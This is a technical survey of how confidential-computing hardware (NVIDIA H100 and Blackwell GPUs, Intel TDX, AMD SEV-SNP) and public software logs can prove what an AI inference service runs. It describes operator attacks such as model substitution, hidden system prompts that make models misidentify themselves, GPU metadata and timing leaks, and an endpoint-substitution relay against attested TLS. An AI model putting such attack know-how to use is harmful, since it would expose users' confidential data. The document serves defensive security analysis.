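# Attestation of confidential GPUs and public software logs for AI inference services

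## What a user of a remote AI service cannot see, and the tools for checking it

A person who sends a prompt to a remote AI service gets text back but has no direct way to find out which program or model produced it. Confidential computing and software transparency are techniques for checking what runs on someone else's computer. Confidential computing uses chips that isolate a running program from the machine's owner and sign a statement of what they loaded. With software transparency, a company lists every version of its server software in a public record and cannot remove an entry without being noticed. Since about 2023, companies have applied both techniques to AI inference, which means running a trained model on a user's request.

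Suppose a building contractor and its steel supplier disagree about who should pay for a four-month delay, and neither wants to show the other its internal cost records. They agree to have one named model, whose weights anyone can download, read both sets of records under a prompt they drafted together, and to accept the figure it returns. Neither owns hardware that can run the model, so they rent hardware from a third company. The American Arbitration Association and its international arm already offer something close to this, an AI arbitrator for two-party construction disputes on documents alone, although both parties must opt in and a human arbitrator authorizes every award (AAA-ICDR, 2025). *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) goes further and argues that a capable model could itself serve as the trusted third party. In that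 proposal, the parties agree on the model, the prompt, and limits on inputs and outputs, and they need some way to verify that the server complies with all of these terms.

The operator, whoever runs the servers, can depart from such an agreement in several places without either firm noticing. The crudest departure is to substitute a different model, usually to save money. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) lists the possible substitutes as a smaller model of the same family, an unrelated model, or a fine-tuned variant. The clearest evidence of such swaps comes from tests of unofficial resellers. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) identified 17 of these services used in 187 academic papers, then tested 24 endpoints at three of the services. Eleven endpoints failed a fingerprint test, which compares a model's answers to chosen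 questions with the known response patterns of other models. On a medical exam benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82 percent through Google's own interface and about 37 percent through the resellers. Fingerprint tests are probabilistic, and the failure rate in this gray market cannot be assumed to apply to the large providers.

Quantization, which rounds a model's weights to fewer bits so that the model needs less memory, is far harder to detect than the use of a different model. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to tell a model's ordinary answers from those of its quantized copy, and accuracy across four models was between 48.7 and 51.7 percent, which is about chance. The same kind of classifier tells different models apart with about 98 percent accuracy.

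The user also cannot see the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's request. Even if the service runs the right weights, one added line telling the model to resolve doubtful entries in the supplier's favor could decide the dispute. Asking the model what it is would not help much. Cai and colleagues found that a one-line system prompt was generally enough to make three non-Llama models identify themselves as Meta's Llama.

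The code around the model also affects the answer, because it sets the randomness of the output, shortens documents that are too long, and may forward the request elsewhere. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (2026) notes that gateways, services that pass requests on to many providers, do not expose their routing or model selection to clients. Overbilling is harder to detect because, as *IMMACULATE* (2026) points out, a false token count leaves no trace in the answer.

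Last, the operator may keep the request. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the company's 2024 description of its AI servers, notes that outside researchers generally cannot verify a service's promise not to log user data. An engineer can break that promise without malice, for example by logging thousands of requests while troubleshooting a load balancer, the machine that spreads traffic across servers.

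Statistical testing catches some of this. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, measure how improbable each returned answer is under a local copy of the claimed model, correct for the provider's likely temperature setting, and count the outliers. In 13 of 16 trial settings, their test had at least a 69 percent chance of catching a provider that swapped one answer in ten, using 200 requests that cost less than 16 cents in total. In one of the other three, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, the chance never rose above 7 percent, even with a quarter of the answers swapped. In 79 percent of audits with short answers and 99 percent with long ones, the test also flagged an endpoint that openly adds its own system prompt, so an auditor cannot tell from an alarm what has changed. A dishonest server that recognizes test questions can also send them to the genuine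 model. The two firms have only one question and will get one answer, and Mei and colleagues write that an occasional swap is "invisible in any single response".

### Confidentiality and integrity

The firms want both confidentiality and integrity from the server. Confidentiality means that the operator cannot read their records. Integrity means that the answer came from the agreed code and weights, without alterations to either. A server can provide one without the other. For example, it could keep the records sealed but run a cheaper model, or run the agreed model but copy the records to a disk that the operator can read.

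Designers built the deployed schemes mainly for confidentiality. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a set of design principles from the security firm Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, defines the goal as protecting user data, model weights, or both. It requires that the model's owner be able to confirm which program receives the weights. It lists the matching check for users, on the program that receives their data, as "optional", but acknowledges that a user without this check must trust the model's owner as well as the hosting company. Apple's five core requirements for its system also concern the handling of personal data.

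Both goals involve identifying the code. A user has little reason to trust a promise to delete requests without knowing which program receives them, so a serious privacy scheme ends up identifying its software anyway. The goals differ on the weights. The contractor and the supplier mainly need proof of which weights the server loaded. A designer who cares only about privacy has less reason to give users that proof, because a smaller model behind the same code leaks no more than a larger one.

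A privacy scheme typically guards against the owner of the hardware and trusts the company that wrote the software, but in the firms' dispute either might have a reason to cheat. In *Beyond Training*, a survey of ways to govern AI at the point of use, Ansari (2026) distinguishes the developer of a model from the deployer who serves it, and lists a deployer that lies about the model's identity or subverts attestation as a separate threat. Ansari rates none of the survey's twenty mechanisms adequate against a deployer with the resources of a state.

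Cryptography could in principle let a user check a remote service without trusted hardware. With a zero-knowledge proof, for instance, a server can prove that it ran a given computation without revealing the model's weights. But cryptographic methods are slow. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) puts the reported overhead of cryptographic private inference at hundreds of seconds per token (a word or part of one). Trusted hardware adds far less overhead, but the user has to trust its maker.

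### The building blocks

A cryptographic hash is a short, fixed-length number that anyone can compute from a file of any size. If the two firms hash the same prompt, they get the same value, but if one of them moves a comma, its value changes completely. With a modern hash function, nobody knows how to construct a second file that gives the same value. A *measurement* is the hash that a machine computes and records as it loads a piece of software, firmware or configuration.

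A digital signature ties a message to the holder of a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. If the contractor signs the hash of the agreed prompt, the supplier can later prove which text the contractor accepted.

A public key is only a number, so the supplier also needs to know whose it is. A certificate is a signed statement that a key belongs to a particular holder. Certificates form chains. The chip maker uses its root key to sign the certificate of a production key, then uses the production key to sign the certificate of the individual chip inside the server. The supplier needs only the root key in advance. That key is a *root of trust*, a key or component that everyone has to assume is trustworthy and on which all later checks depend.

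A nonce is a random number used only once. The supplier's computer sends a new nonce with each request and checks that the signed reply contains it, so the operator cannot reuse an old reply from when the right software was still running.

Measured boot extends hashing to a machine's whole startup. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues describe a device with three layers in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, the 2023 Internet Engineering Task Force document that gives the field much of its vocabulary. Code in read-only memory measures the bootloader before starting it, and the bootloader then measures the operating system's kernel. Each hash is stored where the program it describes cannot alter it. An operator can still boot a doctored kernel, but the kernel's hash is recorded before it runs.

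A *trusted execution environment* (TEE) is a part of a chip that isolates running code and data from the rest of the machine, including the machine owner's operating system. An administrator who dumps the server's memory finds encrypted bytes. A *confidential VM* is a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, that runs inside a TEE with its memory encrypted against the host. A cloud company that rents one to an AI service cannot look inside it, but can start it or switch it off, so the protection does not guarantee that the service stays available. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes how, when a GPU does the heavy computation, the confidential VM typically verifies the GPU and then extends its protection to include it.

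*Remote attestation* puts the pieces together: the hardware signs its measurements so that a distant party can check them. Duddu and He write the core of it as

σ = Sign(Hash(Code), nonce)

where the signing key never leaves the chip. The supplier sends a nonce. The chip returns an *attestation report*, the signed list of measurements, which Intel calls a quote. A *verifier*, the program or service that checks the report on the supplier's behalf, follows the certificates up to the chip maker's root key, checks the signature and the nonce, and compares the measurements with the values it expects.

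*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's version of the technology, lists what an operator could do undetected without attestation: run the program unencrypted while claiming otherwise, modify it before loading, or run an impostor that behaves like the original. With attestation, altered code and impostors produce wrong measurements, and a machine outside the protected mode cannot produce a valid report.

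The nonce shows that the signature is recent, but Birkholz and colleagues warn that the machine may have taken the measurements at startup, weeks earlier. An attacker who breaks into a correctly loaded program while it runs can leave those measurements unchanged.

### Why a signed hash is not enough

If every check succeeds, the supplier knows that a genuine chip loaded software with a certain hash, but not what that software does, because nobody can recover a program from its hash. The verifier compares the report with published measurements called *reference values*, and someone has to supply these and be able to say what each one stands for. Birkholz and colleagues treat supplying them as a separate role, usually the manufacturer's, but allow one organization to hold several roles. If the operator provides both the server and the reference values, a match shows only that the server loaded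 software on the operator's own list.

The cleanest remedy is to let users check the software themselves, as in *Sharing without Showing* (2024), a system for analyzing pooled data. Its users receive the source code, read it, compile it and compare the resulting hash with the attested one. This requires a *reproducible build*, a process by which anyone can turn the published source into the identical binary. The company must also be willing to publish, and AI companies often keep their serving code and models private. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that having to disclose all of this limits the possible uses.

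According to *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026), cloud customers in practice often receive guarantees about the platform and its state at launch but little or no view of the code that runs. The paper distinguishes four levels of attestation, the lowest of which covers only the processor and its security engine. A report at that level would show the two firms that their records are inside a real TEE, but not which model is processing them.

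Public logs fill part of the gap. A *transparency log* is a public record to which entries can be added but not changed or removed without detection. A company that enters the hash of each release there publicly commits to it, and anyone can later ask what a given entry was. The supplier can also check that its server runs a release on the public list rather than a special, unlisted one. Apple's devices make this check automatically and send data only to servers that attest to running publicly logged software.

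A log entry proves only that somebody published something. *Attestable Audit* (2026) makes this point about code transparency services, which record signed claims about builds and reviews in a public ledger and issue receipts for them. These services do not settle what an audit of undisclosed source code means, or how to link the audit to the hash that the hardware reports. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* stresses that the surrounding system must also ensure that every relevant event reaches the log that users inspect. If the user's software will connect to a server whose measurements are missing from the log, the operator can leave out a version it does not want users to inspect.

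### From processor enclaves to confidential GPUs

The early hardware had far too little memory to run a large AI model. Intel's SGX protected individual programs in compartments called enclaves, and *Confidential Attestation* (2020) puts the memory available to them at about 96 megabytes on most commercial machines. A model with 70 billion weights, at one byte each, needs roughly 700 times that much. Confidential VMs, built on AMD's SEV-SNP or Intel's TDX, avoided this limit by protecting a whole virtual machine, which could run ordinary server software.

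That left the GPU, a separate chip that does nearly all the arithmetic for large models. The H100 was the first GPU with a confidential mode. NVIDIA opened the mode for early access in July 2023 and made it generally available with version 12.4 of its CUDA software. That release supported one GPU per virtual machine. The mode also requires an AMD or Intel processor that can host a confidential virtual machine.

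Apple's Private Cloud Compute, introduced in 2024, ran on servers with Apple's own chips and combined attestation with a public log. Apple acknowledged that specialized mechanisms such as SGX and Amazon's Nitro attestation already existed, but said no widely deployed method let a phone or browser confirm that a service was running the software it claimed to run.

The two lines of development joined on June 8, 2026, when Apple announced that some of its AI processing would move to Google's data centers, as reported in MacRumors' *Apple's Private AI Will Run on Google's Servers* (2026). Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* lists the parts as NVIDIA GPUs in confidential mode, Intel processors with TDX, and Google's Titan security chip. NVIDIA adds that the GPUs belong to its Blackwell generation, which is two years newer than the H100's. In *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*, Patil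 and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) describe the result from Google's side as a serving platform that the two companies built together. According to Apple, nobody had previously combined such parts into a complete system at global scale. Apple also said that the new servers would gain their full protections gradually during a preview period that summer.

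## How an NVIDIA GPU proves its state and protects its traffic

If the contractor and the supplier rent a server with an H100, a confidential VM on the server's processor receives their records and keeps them in encrypted memory. But the model runs on the GPU, so the records must leave the VM over PCIe, the connection between processor and GPU, where the operator can intercept traffic. Before software in the VM sends anything, it needs evidence that the device at the other end is a genuine NVIDIA GPU in confidential mode, as well as encryption keys that only the VM and the GPU hold.

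NVIDIA publishes overviews of how the H100 proves its state and protects its traffic, but keeps most of the firmware and some of the driver software closed. The most detailed outside account is *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at IBM and Ohio State University, published at the MLSys conference in 2026. It reconstructs the design from NVIDIA's papers, patents and open-source code, and from the researchers' own observations of a running system.

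### Signed firmware and secure boot

The operator physically controls the GPU and can try to load altered firmware. To prevent this, the H100 uses secure boot, which allows only firmware signed by NVIDIA to run. Several small processors inside the GPU start in sequence. Code fixed permanently in the chip authenticates the firmware of the first one, the Foundation Security Processor. On some boards, an external security chip also checks that firmware.

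NVIDIA's driver, which runs in the confidential VM, then passes the GPU the firmware for its GPU System Processor, the part that takes commands from the driver. The Foundation Security Processor checks the signature on the first portion of this firmware, and that portion checks the rest before starting it. SEC2, a processor that handles much of the work specific to confidential mode, starts last. Gu and colleagues take this startup order from an NVIDIA engineer's forum post because the handover to SEC2 happens inside the chip, where they could not observe it.

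A valid signature shows only that NVIDIA released the firmware at some point, and an old release with a known flaw may still have one. The GPU therefore also measures its firmware so that a verifier can see which version is running. *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023), NVIDIA's white paper for the early-access release, gives this as the reason to check the attestation report even though NVIDIA signs all the firmware.

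The operator can switch confidential mode on or off from the host, and the change takes effect when the GPU next resets. During the reset, the GPU locks its memory until the firmware has erased it, so the next user cannot read the previous user's data. A GPU with the mode off will run the same model and give the same answers, so a user who wants the protection needs evidence that the operator turned it on.

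### From a fused key to NVIDIA's root certificate

During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a unique private key into the fuses of each H100. According to Nertney, the company keeps the matching public key and destroys every other copy of the private key. Outsiders cannot check this, so everything that follows depends on how NVIDIA handled keys in the factory.

The fused key does not sign attestation reports directly. At each full reset, the GPU combines its fused secret with measurements of its firmware to derive a separate attestation key:

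attestation key = f(fused secret, firmware measurements)

The derivation is deterministic, so the same chip with the same measured firmware always produces the same key, and changing that firmware changes the key. The GPU then uses the fused key to sign a certificate for the attestation key.

A verifier follows a chain of five certificates from the attestation key up to NVIDIA. The GPU supplies the first two: the attestation certificate and the device identity certificate, which identifies the individual chip. The driver supplies the next three: the provisioner certificate, the model certificate, and NVIDIA's root certificate. A compromised driver could supply a false root and a chain that matches it, so the verifier discards the root it receives and uses its own copy.

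The verifier also checks with an NVIDIA service whether the company has revoked any of the certificates. Nobody can replace a key burned into a chip, so if an attacker extracts one, NVIDIA can only revoke that chip's certificate. A verifier that works offline with an old revocation list would still accept the stolen key.

### What the GPU's report contains

After validating the certificate chain, the verifier requests an attestation report and supplies a nonce of at least 128 bits. The GPU returns a report signed with the attestation key. The report contains 64 measurement records, each with the hash of one component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. Another block of data identifies the versions of the driver and the VBIOS, the startup firmware stored on the GPU's board.

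NVIDIA publishes the reference values in signed files called reference integrity manifests, with separate manifests for the driver and the VBIOS. The verifier uses the version identifiers in the report to download the right pair. It checks each manifest's signature and certificates, then compares every measurement in the report with the values the manifests allow. If any measurement does not match, the GPU is not in the expected state.

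If everything matches, software in the confidential VM can switch the GPU to its READY state. Until then, the GPU does not run programs written for CUDA, NVIDIA's system for general computation on GPUs. The VM's software sends the command to switch, so the READY state is evidence of a successful check only if that software can be trusted not to send the command without one.

The report covers the GPU's firmware, the driver version, and the configuration, including whether confidential mode is on. For the configuration, NVIDIA chose to measure only the registers (small storage cells that hold settings and status) that matter most for security, because a GPU has too many registers and too much memory for the company to publish an expected value for everything.

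The GPU's report does not cover the AI service, because the serving program, the model's weights and the user's request all reach the GPU as data after it has started. A server running the model the two firms agreed on can therefore return the same 64 measurements as one running a cheaper substitute. Evidence about the program has to come from the confidential VM's report, and tying the weights to that evidence takes a further step. The GPU's report does identify the driver's version, but the driver runs on the processor, so only the VM's report can show whether someone has altered it.

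Users still have to trust NVIDIA for the parts the report covers, because NVIDIA makes the chip, writes the firmware, publishes the reference values and decides which certificates to revoke. A match with the reference values shows that the GPU is running firmware NVIDIA released. Most of that firmware is closed source, so users cannot build it from source and look for flaws or hidden functions, as they could with a reproducible build.

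### Local and remote verification

NVIDIA runs one service for revocation checks, one for reference manifests, and a third, the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service, that performs the whole verification for the user. Users can instead run a local verifier, an open-source program that does the comparison inside the confidential VM, though it ordinarily still contacts NVIDIA for manifests and revocation status.

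With the remote service, NVIDIA's software in the VM generates the nonce, collects the GPU's signed report and certificates, and sends everything to NVIDIA over an encrypted web connection. The service checks the certificates, signature and measurements much as a local verifier would, then returns a signed token containing the result. The token expires after a set time. Anyone who receives it can check it against NVIDIA's published public keys, then apply their own rules about which results to accept.

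In the 2023 design, the service stores each nonce for 24 hours to stop an attacker from reusing old evidence. Nertney describes this record as local to one server instance, so another instance could accept the same evidence again, though a recipient who chose the nonce would still notice the reuse. The service also applies its own policy, which can approve a GPU despite some mismatched measurements if NVIDIA knows about the discrepancy. A recipient who wants an exact match has to check the individual results in the token as well as the overall verdict.

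Local verification suits a company that rents a confidential VM and controls the software in it. The supplier in the construction dispute does not control that software, so it cannot rely on a local verifier's "pass" without first establishing what else is running in the VM. A token from the remote service is more useful to the supplier because the operator cannot forge NVIDIA's signature. But the service has to be reachable, and the supplier relies on NVIDIA for the verdict as well as the reference values. The token also does not by itself show that the GPU it describes will process the supplier's request.

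Neither method normally runs for each request. Attestation typically happens once, at startup, so it adds no delay to individual requests, according to NVIDIA's 2026 blog post *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*. Birkholz and colleagues' warning about old startup measurements therefore also applies to GPUs.

### Keys, staging buffers and the firewall

When the driver loads, it opens a secure session with the GPU System Processor and the two negotiate a shared secret. They derive all their session keys from this secret. The list that Gu and colleagues compiled for the H100 comes to 44 keys:

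- six for traffic with the GPU System Processor
- six for SEC2
- 32 for the copy engines, the parts of the GPU that move large blocks of data

The H100 has eight copy engines available for secure transfers. Each engine has separate keys for each direction of traffic, and separate keys for ordinary programs and the operating system's kernel. The GPU discards all the keys when it resets.

The processor blocks outside devices, including the GPU, from reading the confidential VM's private memory. The VM and the GPU therefore exchange data through *staging buffers* (NVIDIA calls them bounce buffers), which are areas of ordinary memory that the VM, the GPU and the host can all read. To send the contractor's records to the model, software in the VM encrypts them in private memory and places the encrypted copy in a staging buffer. A copy engine fetches the copy, checks that nobody has altered it,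 and decrypts it into a protected region of the GPU's memory. The model's answer returns the same way. The host can copy everything in the buffer, but the data is encrypted.

The encryption method, AES-GCM, attaches an authentication tag to each message, and the receiver rejects any message whose tag does not match. Both ends also count messages and use the count in the encryption. If the operator records a valid message and resends it later, the check fails because the receiver's count has increased.

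The operator might also try to bypass the buffers. On an ordinary server, an administrator can read and change a GPU's control registers and memory through address ranges that the GPU exposes over PCIe. In confidential mode, a firewall blocks access to most of the registers and to the whole protected region. The GPU also disables its debugging port and limits the server's management controller to basic health information. It turns off performance counters because an observer could use them to infer what the GPU is computing.

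Data is unencrypted inside the GPU because the computing cores need it in that form, and Nertney confirms that the H100 does not encrypt its memory. The memory sits in the same package as the cores, which NVIDIA considers enough protection against common tools for tapping a connection. NVIDIA does not intend the design to resist sophisticated physical attacks. Physical access can also let an attacker forge attestation evidence for the CPU as well as the GPU.

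### What the IBM and Ohio State researchers found

Gu and colleagues tested whether the firewall and the encryption work as NVIDIA describes. They used a server with AMD processors and eight H100s, and assigned one H100 to a confidential VM. They modified NVIDIA's open-source drivers to log what passed through them, and replaced a standard encryption library with a version that recorded every call. They also copied the shared memory from the host's side, as a dishonest operator could.

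The researchers tested the firewall by reading every four-byte field in the 16-megabyte range through which the host reaches the registers, about 4.2 million fields. With confidential mode off, 7.94 percent of the fields returned a value other than zero or an error code. With it on, only 1,042 fields (0.02 percent) did. Nearly all the others returned zero, which hides even whether a register exists at that address. NVIDIA has not documented what most registers do, so the researchers could not tell whether the 1,042 fields reveal anything useful. They call on NVIDIA to explain what these registers do and why managing the GPU requires them. The scan only read the fields, so it does not show which ones the host can change.

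The traffic protection had more definite gaps. When the driver sends a command to the GPU System Processor, it encrypts the content but leaves the metadata readable, including sequence numbers, message lengths, and pointers to the next message in the queue. An attacker can easily find this metadata, even in a large memory, by scanning page by page for one that begins with its own address, as the queue's address table does.

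The operator can use this metadata to see when the driver issues commands and sometimes guess their type from their length. The operator can also change the pointers, which could make the GPU skip commands, repeat them or run them in the wrong order. Gu and colleagues describe this as a possible partial loss of integrity, but do not demonstrate an attack that changes a model's answer or recovers a user's data.

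An observer who times memory transfers between the driver and the GPU System Processor can also tell large ones from small ones. In the 4,394 transfers the researchers recorded, those of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer than those of 8 to 256 bytes.

They also found a weakness in how the driver has the GPU erase freed memory. The driver signs its erase commands, which prevents tampering, but does not encrypt them. The signal that reports a finished erasure has no protection, because SEC2 can decrypt data but cannot encrypt it. An operator could therefore watch the erasures and tamper with the completion signals.

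User data, model weights and the programs that run on the GPU all travel through NVIDIA's closed CUDA software. This path matters most to the two firms, but Gu and colleagues rate both its confidentiality and its integrity as unknown. They did see the software fetch session keys for the copy engines and SEC2, as one would expect if it encrypts the data.

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026), a later study of the newer B200 GPU, provides some of the missing evidence. Asad and Grunseid copied 8.25 gibibytes of data from a GPU to a confidential VM and monitored the encryption library. The library decrypted 8.44 gibibytes during the transfer, about what one would expect if NVIDIA's software encrypts all bulk data in that direction. The test does not show how the software protects smaller items, such as the instructions for launching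 a program.

Gu and colleagues recommend that NVIDIA encrypt the metadata along with the commands, and either make commands take constant time or randomly vary their timing. They reported all their findings to NVIDIA's product security team but do not mention a reply.

### What changed with Blackwell

A large model often needs more memory than one GPU has, so a server splits it across several. The GPUs then exchange intermediate results over NVLink, NVIDIA's direct connection between GPUs. In 2023, NVIDIA planned to encrypt these transfers on the H100. The mode it eventually released for servers with eight Hopper GPUs (the H100's generation) leaves NVLink traffic between GPUs unencrypted (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*). NVIDIA dropped the encryption for speed and extended attestation to the switches that connect the GPUs. Attestation can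 reveal a switch with the wrong firmware, but it does not prevent someone with the right equipment from reading the data on the wires.

Blackwell, the generation that Apple's service uses in Google's data centers, closes this gap. Its GPUs encrypt NVLink traffic, and up to eight can serve one confidential VM. According to an answer in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, dedicated hardware encrypts the traffic at close to the link's full speed. Asad and Grunseid measured a somewhat larger slowdown. Encryption reduced the speed of direct copies between B200s by 11 to 18 percent and raised the delay for a small write from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds.

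Blackwell adds the option of moving data between the processor and GPU without staging buffers. Under a standard called TDISP, a confidential VM can check a GPU and then give it access to the VM's private memory, while hardware encrypts the PCIe link. This would remove much of the copying and the risk that a driver leaves data unprotected in a buffer. The processor, firmware and drivers must also support the method. Gu and colleagues note that NVIDIA's version 590 driver still used staging buffers on both GPU generations, and that Linux received its first support for the new method in February 2026. As of June 2026, Asad and Grunseid did not have the new method on their B200 server.

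Claims that Blackwell encrypts the GPU's own memory need more caution. Asad and Grunseid write that confidential mode keeps data encrypted in GPU memory, but they did not test this, and NVIDIA's papers do not support it. Nertney and Mandakolathur present encrypted NVLink as a difference between the generations and mention no such change for memory. Their paper does refer to keys that encrypt "the virtual machine and GPU memories", but the same wording appears in the 2023 paper on the H100, which states plainly that the GPU's memory is not encrypted. On the published evidence, a user should assume that Blackwell, like the H100, relies on memory inside the package being hard to reach.

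NVIDIA's next GPU generation, Rubin, enlarges the protected area. NVIDIA's product page *Confidential AI Solutions* describes a single security domain that spans 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and the links between them.

### The cost in speed

Encryption takes time, and a provider that loses a third of its capacity to it has a strong reason to leave confidential mode off. Asad and Grunseid provide the most detailed public measurements for current hardware. They work for Confidential.ai, a confidential-computing firm that benefits from reports of low overhead. They ran the same models on the same server, with eight B200s and Intel processors, with protection on and off. They assumed the system was secure and did not measure attestation or startup time.

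They conclude that protection costs 1 to 3 percent of throughput on a well-configured system, and 30 to 40 percent with unmodified serving software. The results vary widely with the setup:

| Setup | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|
| One GPU, unmodified SGLang software, 8-billion-parameter model | 34 to 39% |
| One GPU, modified SGLang, 72-billion-parameter model, varying load | about 0% |
| Same, varying lengths of input and output | median 1.2%, worst 6.5% |
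| Four GPUs, 229-billion-parameter model, answers of 2,048 tokens | 1.5% |
| Eight GPUs, same model and answer length | 2.8 to 3.6% |
| Eight GPUs, same model, answers of 256 tokens | 14.4% |

The GPU's arithmetic hardly slows down. Most of the slowdown on a single GPU comes from communication with the CPU. To produce one token, the CPU sends the GPU a long series of commands, each through the encrypted command channel. Asad and Grunseid found that submitting a command took 3.45 microseconds without protection and 15.7 microseconds with it.

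They tested the effect with a synthetic program that imitates a model generating text and issues about 181 commands per step. When the processor submitted each command separately, a step took 2,644 microseconds without protection and 6,358 with it, or 2.41 times as long. They then recorded each step's commands as a CUDA graph, which the processor can launch with a single command. A step took 2,500 microseconds without protection and 2,589 with it, or 1.04 times as long.

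From this they derive a simple rule for the delay that protection adds to each step:

added time ≈ number of commands × 12 microseconds

The rule fits vLLM, a widely used serving program, well. The paper puts vLLM at about 185 commands per step, for which the rule predicts a difference of 2.2 milliseconds, and the measured difference was 2.28. The rule fits the paper's own synthetic test less well, predicting 2.2 milliseconds when the measured difference was 3.7. The added time per command also rose to about 31 microseconds when all eight GPUs were in confidential mode, and the paper advises treating 12 microseconds as a minimum.

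The losses of 34 to 39 percent have a related cause. A serving program normally copies each finished token back to the CPU while the GPU starts on the next one. In confidential mode, the copy has to pass through a staging buffer, and the program waits for it to finish, leaving the GPU idle. At 64 simultaneous requests, this mode reduced the share of time the GPU was busy from 74 to 57 percent. Handing the copying to a separate worker lets the main program carry on. In one single-GPU test, this change cut the time per token from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, which matched the speed without confidential mode.

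The table's figures for unmodified and modified software come from different models, so the drop from over 34 percent to about zero is not a controlled comparison. The larger model spends more time computing each token, which makes any fixed delay a smaller share of the total. The time-per-token test is better evidence that the fix works.

NVIDIA has published its own measurements for the newer B300, using similar software changes and a model with 397 billion parameters. The company advertises up to 98 percent of normal speed. Its table shows throughput losses of 1.0 to 7.5 percent across 14 combinations of load and input length, and only two combinations reach 98 percent. NVIDIA also has a product to sell, but its results and those of Asad and Grunseid both show a typical loss below 10 percent for a large model.

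When a model runs on several GPUs, encrypting the NVLink traffic between them causes a slowdown that better software cannot remove. It occurs mainly while the model reads the input, when the GPUs exchange large amounts of data. A long answer reduces its effect by spreading the delay over more tokens. The construction dispute is an unfavorable case because the records are long and the decision is short. For answers of 256 tokens, Asad and Grunseid measured a performance loss of 9.0 percent with inputs of about 4,000 tokens and 14.5 percent with inputs of about 32,000, on a setup that split the model's attention calculations between GPUs. With a different model, on a setup that avoided this split, the loss fell from 11.1 to 1.9 percent as the input grew. Even the largest of these losses would hardly matter for a single arbitration, but a provider with a 14.5 percent loss would need about a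 sixth more GPUs to handle the same traffic.

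## How processor and GPU evidence is joined and tied to a user's connection

The contractor's and supplier's computers connect to the confidential VM on the server's processor and never exchange data with the GPU directly. The VM holds the GPU driver, the session keys and the program that serves the model. An operator who alters any of these could read the records or change the answer while the GPU still produces a correct report. *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), a technical report by the Athens security firm CENSUS, gives the example of a malicious driver that tampers with the setup of the encrypted session.

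Intel (2026) describes a GPU on its own as "not a complete TEE", and *C8s* (2026), a design for clusters of confidential machines, bases all trust in the GPU on the processor. A user therefore needs evidence about both chips. Engineers call a check that covers both *composite attestation*.

### One connection, step by step

On a server with Intel's TDX, a complete check runs roughly as follows.

1. The VM boots. Intel's TDX module, the software that isolates confidential VMs from the host, measures the VM's startup firmware. Later stages of the startup add their hashes to a further set of registers.
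2. Software in the VM sends the GPU a nonce, checks the signed report that comes back, and switches the GPU to its READY state.
3. The VM creates a key pair and keeps the private key in its encrypted memory.
4. The supplier's computer sends the VM a nonce of its own. The VM writes this nonce and a hash of its public key into the *report data*, a 64-byte field that it can fill as it likes. The quoting enclave, an Intel program that runs outside the VM, then signs the measurements and the report data together as a quote.
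5. The supplier's verifier follows the certificates up to Intel's root key and checks the signature and the nonce. It compares the measurements with the reference values, then hashes the public key it received and compares the result with the report data.
6. If everything matches, the supplier's computer encrypts the records to that public key.

In short:

quote = Sign(measurements, report data)

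report data = nonce, Hash(public key)

AMD's attestation reports also include a field for data that the VM chooses, which the processor does not check. The signature shows only that software in this VM supplied the value, so the verifier has to know from the measurements that the software writes a hash of its own public key there and keeps the private key secret.

### What each check prevents

If the supplier's verifier skips the comparison of measurements, the operator can boot a VM of its own design that saves every document to an outside disk or serves a smaller model. The processor still signs an accurate quote for this VM, the nonce is new, and the key belongs to the VM. Only the comparison would show that the two firms never agreed to this software.

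If the verifier compares the measurements but ignores the key, the operator can run the agreed software in a genuine VM and put an ordinary server in front of it. This server forwards the supplier's nonce to the VM and forwards the quote back, but offers its own public key. The supplier encrypts its cost records to that key. The operator reads them, sends them on to the VM, and returns the VM's answer. The firms would have received the same answer from an honest operator, so nothing in it would alert them. Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026) call this attack an endpoint-substitution relay in *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines*.

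The nonce protects against a narrower attack, in which the operator replays an old quote after stealing the private key of the VM that produced it. The quote contains the hash of that VM's public key, so replaying it helps only someone who has the matching private key. The operator might have extracted that key through a flaw in an old release before the VM shut down. With a nonce, the operator would need a running VM that can still obtain a new quote for the stolen key.

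### Attested TLS

The supplier's computer opens a connection with TLS, the protocol that protects ordinary websites. *Attested TLS* ties the quote to that connection. How it does this matters a great deal, and in 2026 researchers found serious faults in deployed versions.

At the start of a TLS 1.3 connection, the client sends a public value gˣ and the server sends gʸ. Both then compute the secret gˣʸ and derive the encryption keys from it. The server also signs the exchange with its certificate's private key. A common form of attested TLS puts a hash of the certificate's public key in the quote. This ties the quote to a key that the server may use for many connections, but not to the secret of any one connection. An attacker who steals the private key can choose a new y, sign the exchange, and forward the client's nonce to the genuine VM, which returns a new quote for the same public key.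 Every check succeeds, and the attacker can read the traffic.

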